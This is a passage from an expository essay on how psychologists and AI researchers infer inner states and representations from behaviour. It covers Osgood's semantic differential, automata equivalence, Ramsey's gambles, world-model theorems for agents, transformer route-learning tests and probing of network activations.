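The adjectives in both earlier studies were the first ones students thought of, and nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative. For the third analysis, Osgood and colleagues therefore took 289 pairs of opposites from *Roget's Thesaurus*. They had 18 advertising students sort the pairs by similarity of meaning, and discarded pairs until 76 were left. Another 100 students rated 20 concepts on these. Evaluation, potency and activity appeared again, followed by several weaker factors such as stability, novelty and receptivity. But evaluation now accounted for 38% of the variance that the factors explained, down from 69% in the first study. Part of the drop is due to dividing the variance among eight factors instead of four. The rest suggests that evaluation had seemed so dominant partly because so many of the scales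 in the first study were evaluative.

The factors also depend on what people are rating. When people rated politicians and policies, they tended to rate strong things as active too, so potency and activity merged into one factor. When navy sonar operators rated sonar signals, "low" went with "good", whereas in the general studies "high" did. Osgood and colleagues therefore denied that there was a single semantic differential test, and advised investigators to choose scales to suit each problem.

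To compare two concepts, an investigator averages a few scales for each factor and treats the three averages as coordinates. Suppose that 7 means very good, very strong or very active, and that someone rates "kitten" at (6, 2, 5) and "spider" at (2, 3, 5) for evaluation, potency and activity. The distance between them is

√((6 − 2)² + (2 − 3)² + (5 − 5)²) = √17 ≈ 4.1

The largest possible distance is √(3 × 6²) ≈ 10.4. Nearly all of the distance between these two words comes from evaluation, but the distance alone doesn't show that. If the same person put "elephant" at (6, 6, 4), it would also be √17 from "kitten", but because of its higher potency rating. The formula also assumes that a step in potency separates two meanings as much as a step in evaluation does.

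### Ratings as an index

In Osgood's theory, *r*ₘ produces verbal behaviour, and ratings are verbal behaviour. Whether they can serve as an independent index depends on what the investigator wants to explain. If a man rates "spider" as extremely bad on Monday and refuses to go into the cellar on Friday, the rating was independent of the refusal and might help to explain it. The rating can do little to explain why he says that spiders are horrible, because saying so and marking the scale are almost the same act.

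Even in the cellar case, the rating might work for a reason unrelated to *r*ₘ. The man may know that he dislikes spiders and report this on the scale, or he may have learned from other people that "spider" goes with "nasty". To infer *r*ₘ from ratings, Osgood and colleagues had to assume that people have a limited number of mediating reactions, and that each dimension in the ratings corresponds to an opposed pair of them. They described this as "rather tenuous", and admitted that many practical uses of the scales depended little, if at all, on the theory.

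The second factor analysis makes the difficulty worse. Osgood and colleagues saw it as a strength that the same factors appeared without any concepts. But if students produce the evaluation factor just by matching adjectives with adjectives, it may reflect how English adjectives go together rather than reactions to spiders or tornadoes. Someone could know that "kind" goes with "clean" just as they know that "salt" goes with "pepper".

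Some evidence comes from outside the ratings. Osgood had shown in 1948 that when people learn to give one word in response to a stimulus and then have to give its opposite, they are slower and more often fail to answer than when the second word has a similar meaning. He expected this because he thought that opposites produce reactions that inhibit each other. The result is hard to explain by association alone, since opposites are strongly associated and one might expect "black" to make "white" easier to say. Osgood and colleagues also reported that people judge faster when their ratings are more extreme. Speed is a different measure from the position of a mark, although both come from the same judgement. The evaluative scales also agreed well with standard attitude questionnaires, but those consist of verbal judgements too, so the agreement can't show that anything other than words is involved.

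Generalization would have provided a much better test. In 1957, Osgood and colleagues were still planning an experiment on whether the measured distance between two words predicts how much a reaction to one spreads to the other. An experimenter could pair a word with a mild shock until the word alone changed the person's skin response, then present other words at various distances from it. The skin response isn't verbal, and few people can produce it at will to please the experimenter. If the response weakened steadily with distance, the ratings would have predicted behaviour quite unlike rating words.

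Such an experiment would also have to separate meaning from association. "Black" and "white" are useful for this because they are closely associated but opposite in meaning. If the reaction follows associations, it should spread readily from one to the other. On Osgood's theory, it should hardly spread between them at all, and should instead spread from "black" to words with similar ratings that nobody would think of in response to it.

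### Feeling and reference

The linguist Uriel Weinreich reviewed the book in 1958 and objected that the scales measure how people feel about the thing a word refers to, but not what that thing is. Someone who looks up "spider" in a dictionary needs to learn that the word applies to certain small animals with eight legs. Knowing only that people find something bad, rather weak and fairly active wouldn't let anyone tell whether it was a spider or a mosquito.

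The first factor analysis supports him. The factors accounted for 79% of the variance in ratings on good–bad but only 3% on wet–dry. Osgood and colleagues noticed that the scales their factors explained worst were mostly those that describe what the senses detect, such as red–green, near–far and wet–dry. These are the scales that would help someone distinguish a lake from a desert. They had compared their method to Twenty Questions, in which each answer narrows down what the other player is thinking of, but a player who could ask only how good, strong and active the thing was would usually lose.

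In his reply the following year, Osgood largely accepted that the scales measure feeling and not reference, and he later used the term "affective meaning" for what they capture. The concession was sensible, since an index of how people feel about words is still useful and is all that many applications, such as the study of attitudes, require. But Osgood introduced *r*ₘ to explain how a word comes to stand for one thing rather than another, and the scales can't test that part of his theory if they don't measure which thing a word stands for.

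### Does the middle step do anything?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory itself in 1965. On a one-stage account like Watson's, a word is directly connected to responses. Osgood put *r*ₘ between the word and the responses and considered this a major improvement. Fodor argued that it made no real difference, because *r*ₘ is by definition part of the full reaction to a thing. If each *r*ₘ belongs to the reaction to only one kind of thing, then every statement about the *r*ₘ for spiders can be turned into a statement about the full reaction to spiders, and the two-stage theory differs from the one-stage theory only in that nobody can observe the response. If several full reactions share the same *r*ₘ, such as a touch of fear in the reactions to spiders, snakes and dentists, then *r*ₘ doesn't determine which of these the word means.

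Fodor's argument resembles Skinner's argument that a science can do without inner states, but it is more damaging. Fodor said that if Osgood's inner state did what Osgood needed, it added no content to the simpler theory.

Osgood replied in 1966 that Fodor had treated *r*ₘ as a single thing, when it has several components. The same component can occur in the reactions to many things, while the whole combination occurs in the reaction to only one. Speech sounds work like this. The sounds *b* and *p* differ in whether the vocal cords vibrate, *b* and *d* differ in where the mouth closes, and a few such features are enough to distinguish all the consonants of a language. The words "spider" and "snake" could therefore share a component of fear and still differ in others.

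Shared components would make *r*ₘ useful for predicting behaviour. If a child learns a new response to "spider" that depends on the fear component, the response should partly carry over to "snake" but not to "kitten". A one-stage theory, with a separate connection from each word to each response, doesn't predict this. Its defender could add that similar words have similar connections, but would then need to explain the similarity, and shared components are one way to do so. Osgood's reply therefore seems to answer Fodor in principle.

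However, the components that Osgood could measure are too few. One seven-step scale for each of the three main factors gives only 7³ = 343 combinations, while an adult knows many thousands of words. Three more factors would raise the number to 7⁶ = 117,649, and Osgood and colleagues did think there were further dimensions, but they described the factors they had found beyond the first three as hypotheses for further testing. So the reply to Fodor depends on components that distinguish one thing from another, and Osgood had already conceded to Weinreich that the scales don't capture these.

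### The same dimensions in a language model

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called its embedding. Training fixes these numbers, so they are the same in every sentence. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for Osgood's dimensions in the embeddings of Google's Gemma 3 models and repeated the analysis on Llama and Qwen models.

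They used ratings of 301 words on 28 scales from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. To find the scale from cruel to kind in a model, they took ten pairs of similar opposites, including "cruel" and "kind". They subtracted the embedding of "cruel" from that of "kind", did the same for the other pairs, scaled the differences to equal length, and averaged them. This gives a direction among the embeddings and, unlike a probe, doesn't need training on rated examples. They scored each word by the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

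The scores correlated with the human ratings on every scale, at between 0.3 and 0.7. The relations between scales matched more closely. Scales that were related in the survey were usually related in the model too, and across all pairs of scales the correlation between the two sets of relations was 0.82 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three components, which are much like factors, captured between 40% and 55% of the variance in the models' scores. If the 28 scales had been unrelated, any three components would have captured about 11%.

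The first component was clearly evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. The second was what Kozlowski and colleagues called "vibrancy", rather than potency. Its main scales were blank–colourful and bland–savoury, with "plain" and "base" at one end and "spicy" and "fiery" at the other. It looks a good deal like receptivity, a minor factor in Osgood and colleagues' thesaurus study whose main scales included savoury–tasteless and colourful–colourless. Potency was also the factor that matched worst between Osgood and colleagues' first two studies, so a difference is perhaps least surprising there.

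Kozlowski and colleagues also changed the embeddings to see whether the model's answers would change. They asked the model, for example, whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then moved the embedding of "winter" in the direction of "beautiful", by 35% of its length, and asked again. The model became more likely to answer "kind". In general, the closer two directions were, the more a shift along one changed the answers about the other. For the closest pairs in the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points.

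Some of this follows from geometry. If the cosine similarity between "beautiful" and "kind" is 0.3, moving a word by 35% of its length towards "beautiful" also moves it by about 0.3 × 35% ≈ 10% of its length towards "kind". But geometry doesn't determine the model's answer, because the embedding first passes through many layers of calculation, which could have removed the effect of the change. The experiment therefore shows that a word's position on these directions affects how the model rates it, which the correlations could not show.

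As an index, the embedding scores have an advantage over Osgood's ratings because Kozlowski and colleagues calculated them without asking the model to rate anything, so the scores are independent of the answers they help to predict. But the investigators chose the 28 scales and the pairs of opposites, so the components describe how those scales are related, not how the model organises meaning in general. Osgood and colleagues warned similarly of factor analysis that "you only can get out what you put in".

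The resemblance doesn't support Osgood's theory of meaning. A text-trained model has never seen a spider or been frightened by one, so its embedding for "spider" can't contain a reduced version of its reaction to spiders. In Osgood's terms, all of its words are like "zebra" to a child who has never seen a zebra, except that the child has reacted to real horses and the model hasn't reacted to anything. It has learned only from how people use words, yet something close to two of Osgood's three dimensions still appears.

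This weakens the argument from the dimensions to *r*ₘ in people. If the use of words is enough to produce an evaluation factor in a model, finding one in people's ratings doesn't show that it came from their reactions to things. People might still acquire it that way, and the writers whose text trained the model presumably had feelings about spiders. Separating the two explanations would require people whose reactions change while the language around them stays the same, such as someone successfully treated for a fear of spiders. On Osgood's theory, the word "spider" should seem less bad to her afterwards, even though everyone else talks about spiders as they did before.

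## What inputs and outputs can and cannot determine

Tolman and Osgood could control what a rat or a person encountered and record the response, but they couldn't look inside. For some simple machines, one can prove that an investigator with these limits cannot identify every inner state, however long or clever the experiments. The proofs also show what the investigator can learn instead.

### Two counters

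Imagine a sealed box with a button and a lamp. The lamp is on whenever someone has pressed the button an odd number of times. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", could do this if each press moved it from one state to the other. So could a machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, if each press moved it to the next state, with 3 leading back to 0, and the lamp was on in states 1 and 3.

| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
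|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp on either machine | off | on | off | on | off | on |

After *k* presses, the four-state machine is in the state numbered by the remainder when *k* is divided by 4. That remainder is odd exactly when *k* is odd, so the two machines' lamps always agree. When a rat might have been heading for dim light instead of food, the experimenter could change the lighting. Here she can only press the button and watch, and no sequence of presses will tell the machines apart. Yet they differ inside, since only the four-state machine is in different states after one press and after three.

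In 1956 Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about such machines from outside. He proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, exactly one machine has the fewest states among all those that no experiment can distinguish from a given one, ignoring the states' names. The University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* describes a way to find this smallest machine. The method first groups states with the same output, which here gives {0, 2} and {1, 3}. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same input. A press takes both 0 and 2 into {1, 3}, and both 1 and 3 into {0, 2}, so neither group splits, and the two groups are the states of the two-state machine. If the box also rang a bell in state 0, the output would distinguish state 0 from state 2 immediately and state 1 from state 3 after one more press, so the smallest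 machine would have four states.

Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine's behaviour unless the experimenter already knows something about the machine. A box might act like the two-state machine for a million presses and then leave its lamp off forever. The experimenter can rule this out only if she knows an upper limit on the number of states the box has.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode reached a related result at about the same time. They counted two histories as equivalent if every possible continuation gives the same results after both. Three presses and five presses are equivalent in this sense, but three and four are not. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that the smallest machine has one state for each group of equivalent histories. It can't have fewer, because if two histories leave a machine in the same state, it responds the same way to every continuation,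 so the histories must be equivalent.

Behaviour alone shows that any machine that works the lamp correctly must have at least two internal states. The same reasoning applies to rats. If two equally hungry groups behave differently in the same maze because of what happened to them last week, those events must have left some difference in them. But behaviour sets only a minimum number of states, because a machine can also use different states for histories that lead to the same future behaviour, as the four-state counter does.

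A real system may not be the smallest one that fits its behaviour, because there is no obvious reason for evolution or neural network training to remove every superfluous distinction. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) points out that much of automata theory concerns differences between machines that accept the same sequences. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* applies the point to computer programs as theories of the mind. If two programs always give the same output for the same input, evidence favouring one has to be indirect evidence about the states in between. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that most such evidence concerned relative complexity, for instance how much longer people take as a task gets harder.

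### Pictures and descriptions

Psychologists in the 1970s relied heavily on response times when they argued about mental images. Some held that people imagine an object using something like a picture of it. Others held that people use an abstract description made up of propositions. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour, including response times, could not settle the matter.

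His argument starts from the fact that a representation predicts nothing until a theorist says what processes use it. Suppose a theory has an operation *E* that encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, an operation *T* that transforms the representation, and an operation *D* that turns the result into a response. Writing *DTE* for "apply *E*, then *T*, then *D*", we have

response = *DTE*(stimulus)

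Now take a different kind of representation, and let *f* translate each representation of the old kind into one of the new kind. The translation must be one-to-one, so that it loses no distinctions, and it must be possible to compute the reverse translation *f*⁻¹. A rival theory can then use the operations

*E*′ = *fE*, *T*′ = *fTf*⁻¹, *D*′ = *Df*⁻¹

and its responses will be

*D*′*T*′*E*′ = *Df*⁻¹ · *fTf*⁻¹ · *fE* = *DTE*

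because each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* that comes before it. The two theories use different representations but predict the same response to every stimulus.

Anderson's example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. On a picture theory, people store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid a few degrees at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. On a propositional theory, they store a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles to an axis, and change the angles a few degrees at a time. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted more. Anderson argued that rotating a picture slowly is no less arbitrary than changing a number slowly when it could be changed all at once.

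For the general proof to cover response times, each step of *T*′ has to take as long as the matching step of *T*. If *T*′ had to translate back and forth every time, its translations would need to be very fast. Anderson admitted that this could make a theory less plausible, but he thought one could usually find a simpler process that did the same thing, as with the letters. He allowed that simplicity and efficiency might help decide whether people have separate codes for words and images, but he thought only decisive physiological evidence could show whether an image is a picture or a description.

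In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem didn't support these conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of the competing theories. That assumption is a weak point in the argument, because the description "the cat is beside the mat" leaves open which side the cat is on, whereas a picture has to put it on one side or the other. If people store only the description, they shouldn't be able to say later which side it was. If they can, Anderson could add the side to the description, but his original proposal would still have made a different prediction from the picture theory, and that prediction would have been wrong.

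Noam Chomsky was less worried by such possibilities. He thought that if the best theory of a mental ability includes a certain representation, a psychologist has as much reason to believe in it as a physicist with comparable evidence has to believe in an unseen particle. The mere possibility of another hypothesis that fits the data doesn't make the question unanswerable. That seems fair when nobody has produced the other hypothesis, but Anderson had produced one for the letters.

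Anderson's argument does only limited damage to Tolman's. Both theories of the tilted letter require the person to keep track of its angle, and they disagree only about how she represents it. Similarly, a rat that stores the maze as a miniature drawing and a rat that stores it as a list of distances and directions could take the same short cut. An experimenter could find out that a rat has information about where the food is without finding out what form that information takes. Anderson also pointed out that a theory with equivalents can still be wrong, and that any experiment refuting it refutes all its equivalents.

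### Separating belief from desire

Another difficulty with explaining behaviour by expectancy and demand is that the two affect it together. Suppose that a rat's tendency to enter an arm of a maze equals its expectancy of food there multiplied by its demand for the food. An expectancy of 0.5 and a demand of 0.8 give a tendency of 0.4, as do an expectancy of 0.8 and a demand of 0.5. However often the experimenter observes this tendency, she can't tell whether the rat is unsure of food it wants badly or fairly sure of food it wants less.

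If both arms contain the same food, the rat's demand for it is the same in each, so a tendency twice as strong implies an expectancy twice as strong. But this gives only the ratio of the two expectancies, and the inference fails if the arms contain different foods.

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a solution for people, which was to offer them gambles. Suppose that Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to walk to a café for soup. On a scale where steak is worth 1 and no lunch is worth 0, Anna values soup at 0.8 and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the café has any. Ben values soup at 0.5 and thinks the chance is 0.8. The walk is worth 0.4 to both of them, so they are equally likely to go.

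The investigator first looks for an event that each of them thinks is as likely as not, and that neither cares about for its own sake. She might offer Anna a choice between "steak if this coin lands heads, no lunch if it lands tails" and the same gamble with heads and tails swapped. If *p* is Anna's degree of belief in heads, the first gamble is worth *p* to her and the second 1 − *p*. Anna wants steak, so if she doesn't care which gamble she gets, *p* must be ½.

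The investigator can now use the coin to measure what Anna and Ben want. Offered a choice between soup for certain and an even chance of steak, Anna takes the soup, because she values it at 0.8 and the chance of steak at 0.5, while Ben doesn't mind which he gets. To measure the value Anna puts on soup more exactly, the investigator can look for a lunch that she ranks equally with an even chance of steak, then one halfway in value between that lunch and steak, and so on.

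Finally, the investigator measures their beliefs about the café. She offers each of them a choice between two bets: steak if the café has soup, or steak if the coin lands heads. Both bets have the same prize, so only belief matters. Anna is indifferent, while Ben prefers to bet on the café. In general, if someone is indifferent between a lunch worth *x* for certain and a bet that gives her steak if *q* is true and no lunch otherwise, her degree of belief in *q* is *x*.

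Ramsey's method depends on strong assumptions. People must choose whatever has the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by the degree of belief in it. There must be enough different outcomes to fill in the scale, and people must have consistent preferences and neither like nor dislike gambling itself. If Ben hated risk, he would take the soup over an even chance of steak, and the investigator would conclude that he valued soup at more than 0.5. So the gambles separate beliefs from desires only if she already has the right rule for how the two combine.

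### Goals of an irrational agent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an investigator needs further assumptions to infer from behaviour both how rational someone is and what he wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value to him of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy (a choice of action for every situation). Any pair that produces the person's actual policy is compatible with his behaviour.

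Consider a man who often takes a second slice of cake and regrets it. Most people would say that he likes cake, also cares about his health, and has limited self-control. But at least three stranger descriptions fit everything he does:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these actions whatever the reward function.
- He wants to do exactly what he does in every situation, and he is perfectly rational.
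- He wants to avoid everything he does, and he always picks the worst action available.

*Any* reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the investigator knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

Choosing the simplest description gives her little reason to exclude the strange ones. Here, a description is simpler if a shorter computer program can specify its planner and reward function. The shortest program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the man's policy with a short addition that applies the planner to the reward function. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the three strange pairs. For example, "reward 1 for the action in the policy and 0 for every other action" gives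 the reward function of the man who wants to do exactly what he does. The shortest program for each strange pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest compatible pair.

The ordinary description is probably much longer, because it would have to specify the man's biases in detail, and these are messy. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the ordinary description was a single character.

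Saying that the man wants to do whatever he does is like defining the rat's expectation as whatever makes it turn left. A psychologist with only a partial record of his behaviour could reject this description because it wouldn't predict what he will do next. A fourth description is harder to reject. In it, the man dislikes both cake and being healthy, and his planner reverses his wishes before acting on them. This description makes the same predictions as the ordinary one in every situation, including ones nobody has observed, and its program is about the same length.

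We reject it because we assume that people don't systematically pursue what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. If so, the inference needs more than behaviour and simplicity, but it isn't hopeless. Ramsey's rule is another such assumption, though a rather demanding one.

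### What an agent must have learned

Psychologists who study cognitive maps are often more optimistic about inferring representations from behaviour. Nour, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia* that behaviour can "strongly imply, and sometimes guarantee" the existence of certain internal representations. A guarantee also needs assumptions, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) state in a theorem they prove in *General agents contain world models*.

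Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state the environment is in, and it can get from any state to any other. It has at least two possible actions, and the chance that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of this chance for every action and every pair of states.

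They also assume that the agent is competent. It receives goals, each of which is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.2, for example, and the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The agent doesn't have to satisfy Ramsey's assumptions about consistent preferences.

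If *P* is the true chance that an action has a certain result, one can recover an estimate of it from the agent's choices, with an error no larger than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If the chance *P* is 0.8, goals have up to 51 steps and the agent is perfect, the error is at most √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, this limit rises to about 0.11. The limit falls as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large compared with a very small *P*.

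The procedure for recovering the estimate is a little like Ramsey's gambles. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that releases a ball with probability 0.8. The experimenter gives it a goal with two alternatives, each requiring ten pulls of the lever. The robot can aim for at most *r* balls or for more than *r*, and its first action commits it to one of them. The experimenter then repeats the test with different values of *r*.

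When *r* is 7, a perfect agent aims for more than 7 balls, which has a 68% chance. When *r* is 8, it aims for at most 8, which has a 62% chance. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the chance of a ball on each pull is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 pulls, the agent would switch at 80, narrowing the range to about 0.79 to 0.80. She can do the same for every action in every state. If the agent isn't perfect, it may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

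The theorem proved by Richens and colleagues avoids the problem of separating beliefs from desires because the experimenter chooses the goals and measures how well the agent achieves them. They contrast it with an earlier theorem by Leonard Savage, who showed that if someone's preferences satisfy certain rules, there are beliefs and values that would make their choices optimal. Richens and colleagues point out that we might be able to assign beliefs and values even to an agent that acts at random, which has not had to learn anything.

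The result requires varied goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent only has to be good at goals it can reach with its next action, its choices don't usefully limit what any of the chances could be. Such an agent needs to pick the action most likely to work, but it can do that without any information about how likely that action is to work. For example, a rat that always chooses the better of two arms might have learned only which arm is better.

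They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. This is encouraging, although most real tasks have far more than 20 states.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues make clear. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would pass the test. The environment with 20 states has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 values of *r* for each, a table would need 100,000 entries to cover questions like the one about the lever, whereas an agent could work out all the answers from the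 2,000 probabilities. A network too small to hold the table would presumably have to store something more compact, but that argument depends on the network's size, which isn't part of the theorem.

An older and more famous claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, has much weaker support. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby used it as the slogan for a theorem they published in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always does the same thing in the same state. A device that did the same thing in *every* state could meet this condition, and nobody would say it contained a model of anything.

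Richens and colleagues also say that some methods of finding world models inside networks risk circular reasoning. These methods change a network's internal state and check that its behaviour changes to match. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who assumes an agent will respond properly to such changes is already assuming that it has a causal model.

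The warning is reasonable if a researcher only assumes the response. But if she makes the change and observes the response, she has evidence for the model, and her reasoning isn't circular just because the response implies a model. Their own theorem works the same way. Competence implies a world model, and they recommend starting from competence because researchers can measure it.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes that in all these theorems someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces, and the investigator recovers the model by changing that information. The paper considers agents that have only their own experience, so any information they have about the environment must be in their memory. This is closer to the case of a rat in a maze, which has to work out where it is and what rewards are available from what has happened so far.

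### Taxi routes

The theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes competence at many goals. A sequence model has usually learned only to predict the next item, and accurate predictions don't guarantee a good model of what produces the sequences. A year before the experiments with planets, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the idea of equivalent histories to test whether sequence models had learned such a model.

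"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" uses a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and 7 columns. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full, and play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but its next move is legal on more than 99% of boards because columns are rarely full. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns. To find out whether a model distinguishes them, one has to look at sequences of moves long enough to be legal on one board and illegal on the other.

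The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as "east, north". Each list began with the starting point and the destination. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One group of transformers trained on the shortest route for each journey, another on routes that were shortest when street lengths varied at random, and a third on random walks.

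The transformers seemed to have learned the map. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and between 96% and 99% of the routes they planned for new journeys were possible. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of partial routes. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If they reach different intersections, some continuations should be legal after only one of them. The table gives the scores, where 1 is perfect.

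| Training routes | Treats the same place alike | Distinctions it makes that are correct | True distinctions it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network trained on shortest routes might reject a legal turn just because the turn isn't on a shortest route. This could explain some of its low scores for distinguishing places. Its low scores for treating different routes to the same place alike are harder to explain this way, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the intersection.

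Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied, using a method that added a false street only when no true street would fit. The map from the network trained on random routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether a few slips could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

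These faults mattered when the networks faced detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely, then let it continue from there. The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time with no detours, 66% with detours at 1% of turns, and 6% with detours at 10% of turns. The network trained on random routes did much better, and about half of its routes were still valid with detours at 75% of turns. It had also done better in the comparisons of histories, so those scores predicted behaviour in a situation new to the networks.

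Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A network trained on random computer-generated games did well in both comparisons and played almost perfectly after being forced to change moves, while one trained on championship games did badly at both. The two networks had scored about equally on earlier tests of their legal moves and activations. Random games probably reach many positions that good players avoid, so tracking the whole board would be more useful for predicting moves in them.

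Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones.

Failing this kind of test is more informative than passing it. The four-state counter would pass perfectly, so a network that makes the same predictions after equivalent routes might still represent those routes differently internally. But if a network's predictions differ after two routes to the same place, they can't depend only on the taxi's location and destination.

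A probe could read the current intersection from the activations of the network trained on random routes 99% of the time, yet the network treated different routes to the same intersection alike only about half the time. Its activations contained information about the taxi's location, but something about the earlier part of the route still affected its predictions.

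## Reading representations from neurons and network activations

Tolman couldn't record what happened in a rat's brain while it chose a path. An experimenter who could read an expectancy or a map from the brain before the rat moved would have the independent information that Skinner thought was seldom available. But a recording alone doesn't show what it represents, as Osgood had complained of muscle recordings. The experimenter has to assign it a meaning, and how she does so determines whether she has an independent index.

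### Cells that fire in one place

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported recordings from single neurons in freely moving rats. The neurons were in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and some fired mainly when the rat was in one particular place. Neuroscientists now call these place cells. In 1978 O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued that the hippocampus contains the rat's cognitive map. Delmore quotes them as calling Tolman's maps "good metaphors", which Tolman did not seem to intend as "existing within the brain, as we propose here". O'Keefe and Nadel had made the map a hypothetical construct with a specific location in the brain, so other researchers could look for it there.

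To find out what a place cell responds to, an experimenter tracks the rat with a camera and splits the floor into small squares. For each square, she divides the number of times the cell fired by the time the rat spent there. Suppose a cell fires ten times a second near the end of the west arm and once every two seconds elsewhere. If she later records ten firings in one second, she can infer without looking that the rat is near the end of the west arm.

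A researcher can work out which location a place cell represents by comparing its firing with the rat's position while the rat wanders with no food to find. She can then use the cell's firing to explain a choice in a maze without circularity, because she didn't use that choice to work out what the cell represents. But the firing indicates where the rat is, and Tolman wanted to know where the rat expected food. Finding that cells for the west arm became active while the rat was still at the choice point would help answer his question.

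A place cell also needn't belong to a map that could guide a short cut. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* describes a theory that place cells arise because the brain encodes what the animal senses as it moves. Neural networks trained only to reproduce their sensory input develop similar units. Place cells also change their preferred places quickly between familiar environments, so the experimenter has to work out their meanings again in each maze. *Biologically-Based Computation* lists other kinds of cell that strengthen the case for a map. Some fire near boundaries, some fire at a certain distance and direction from an object, and "grid cells" fire at regularly spaced points across the floor. A rat would need distances and directions to cross open ground.

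### Training a probe

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network, but often no single activation corresponds to the property she is studying. She can use a probe to look for a combination of activations that does.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. She gives it sentences and records the list of activations for each word. For each possible label, a linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then assigns the word the label with the highest total. If a word's activations are (2, −1), and the weights are (1, 0.5) for "noun" and (−0.5, 1) for "verb", the totals are 1.5 and −2, so the probe labels the word a noun. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the language model, until the probe gives the right labels for one set of sentences. She then tests the probe on new sentences.

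A nonlinear probe has one or more layers of its own between the activations and the label. It can find more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the computation that produces the label.

### Where the labels come from

Training a decoder requires labelled activations. Suppose a network is moving through a maze and a researcher wants to know where it represents the goal as being. She could label each set of activations with the goal's actual position or with the direction in which the network then moved.

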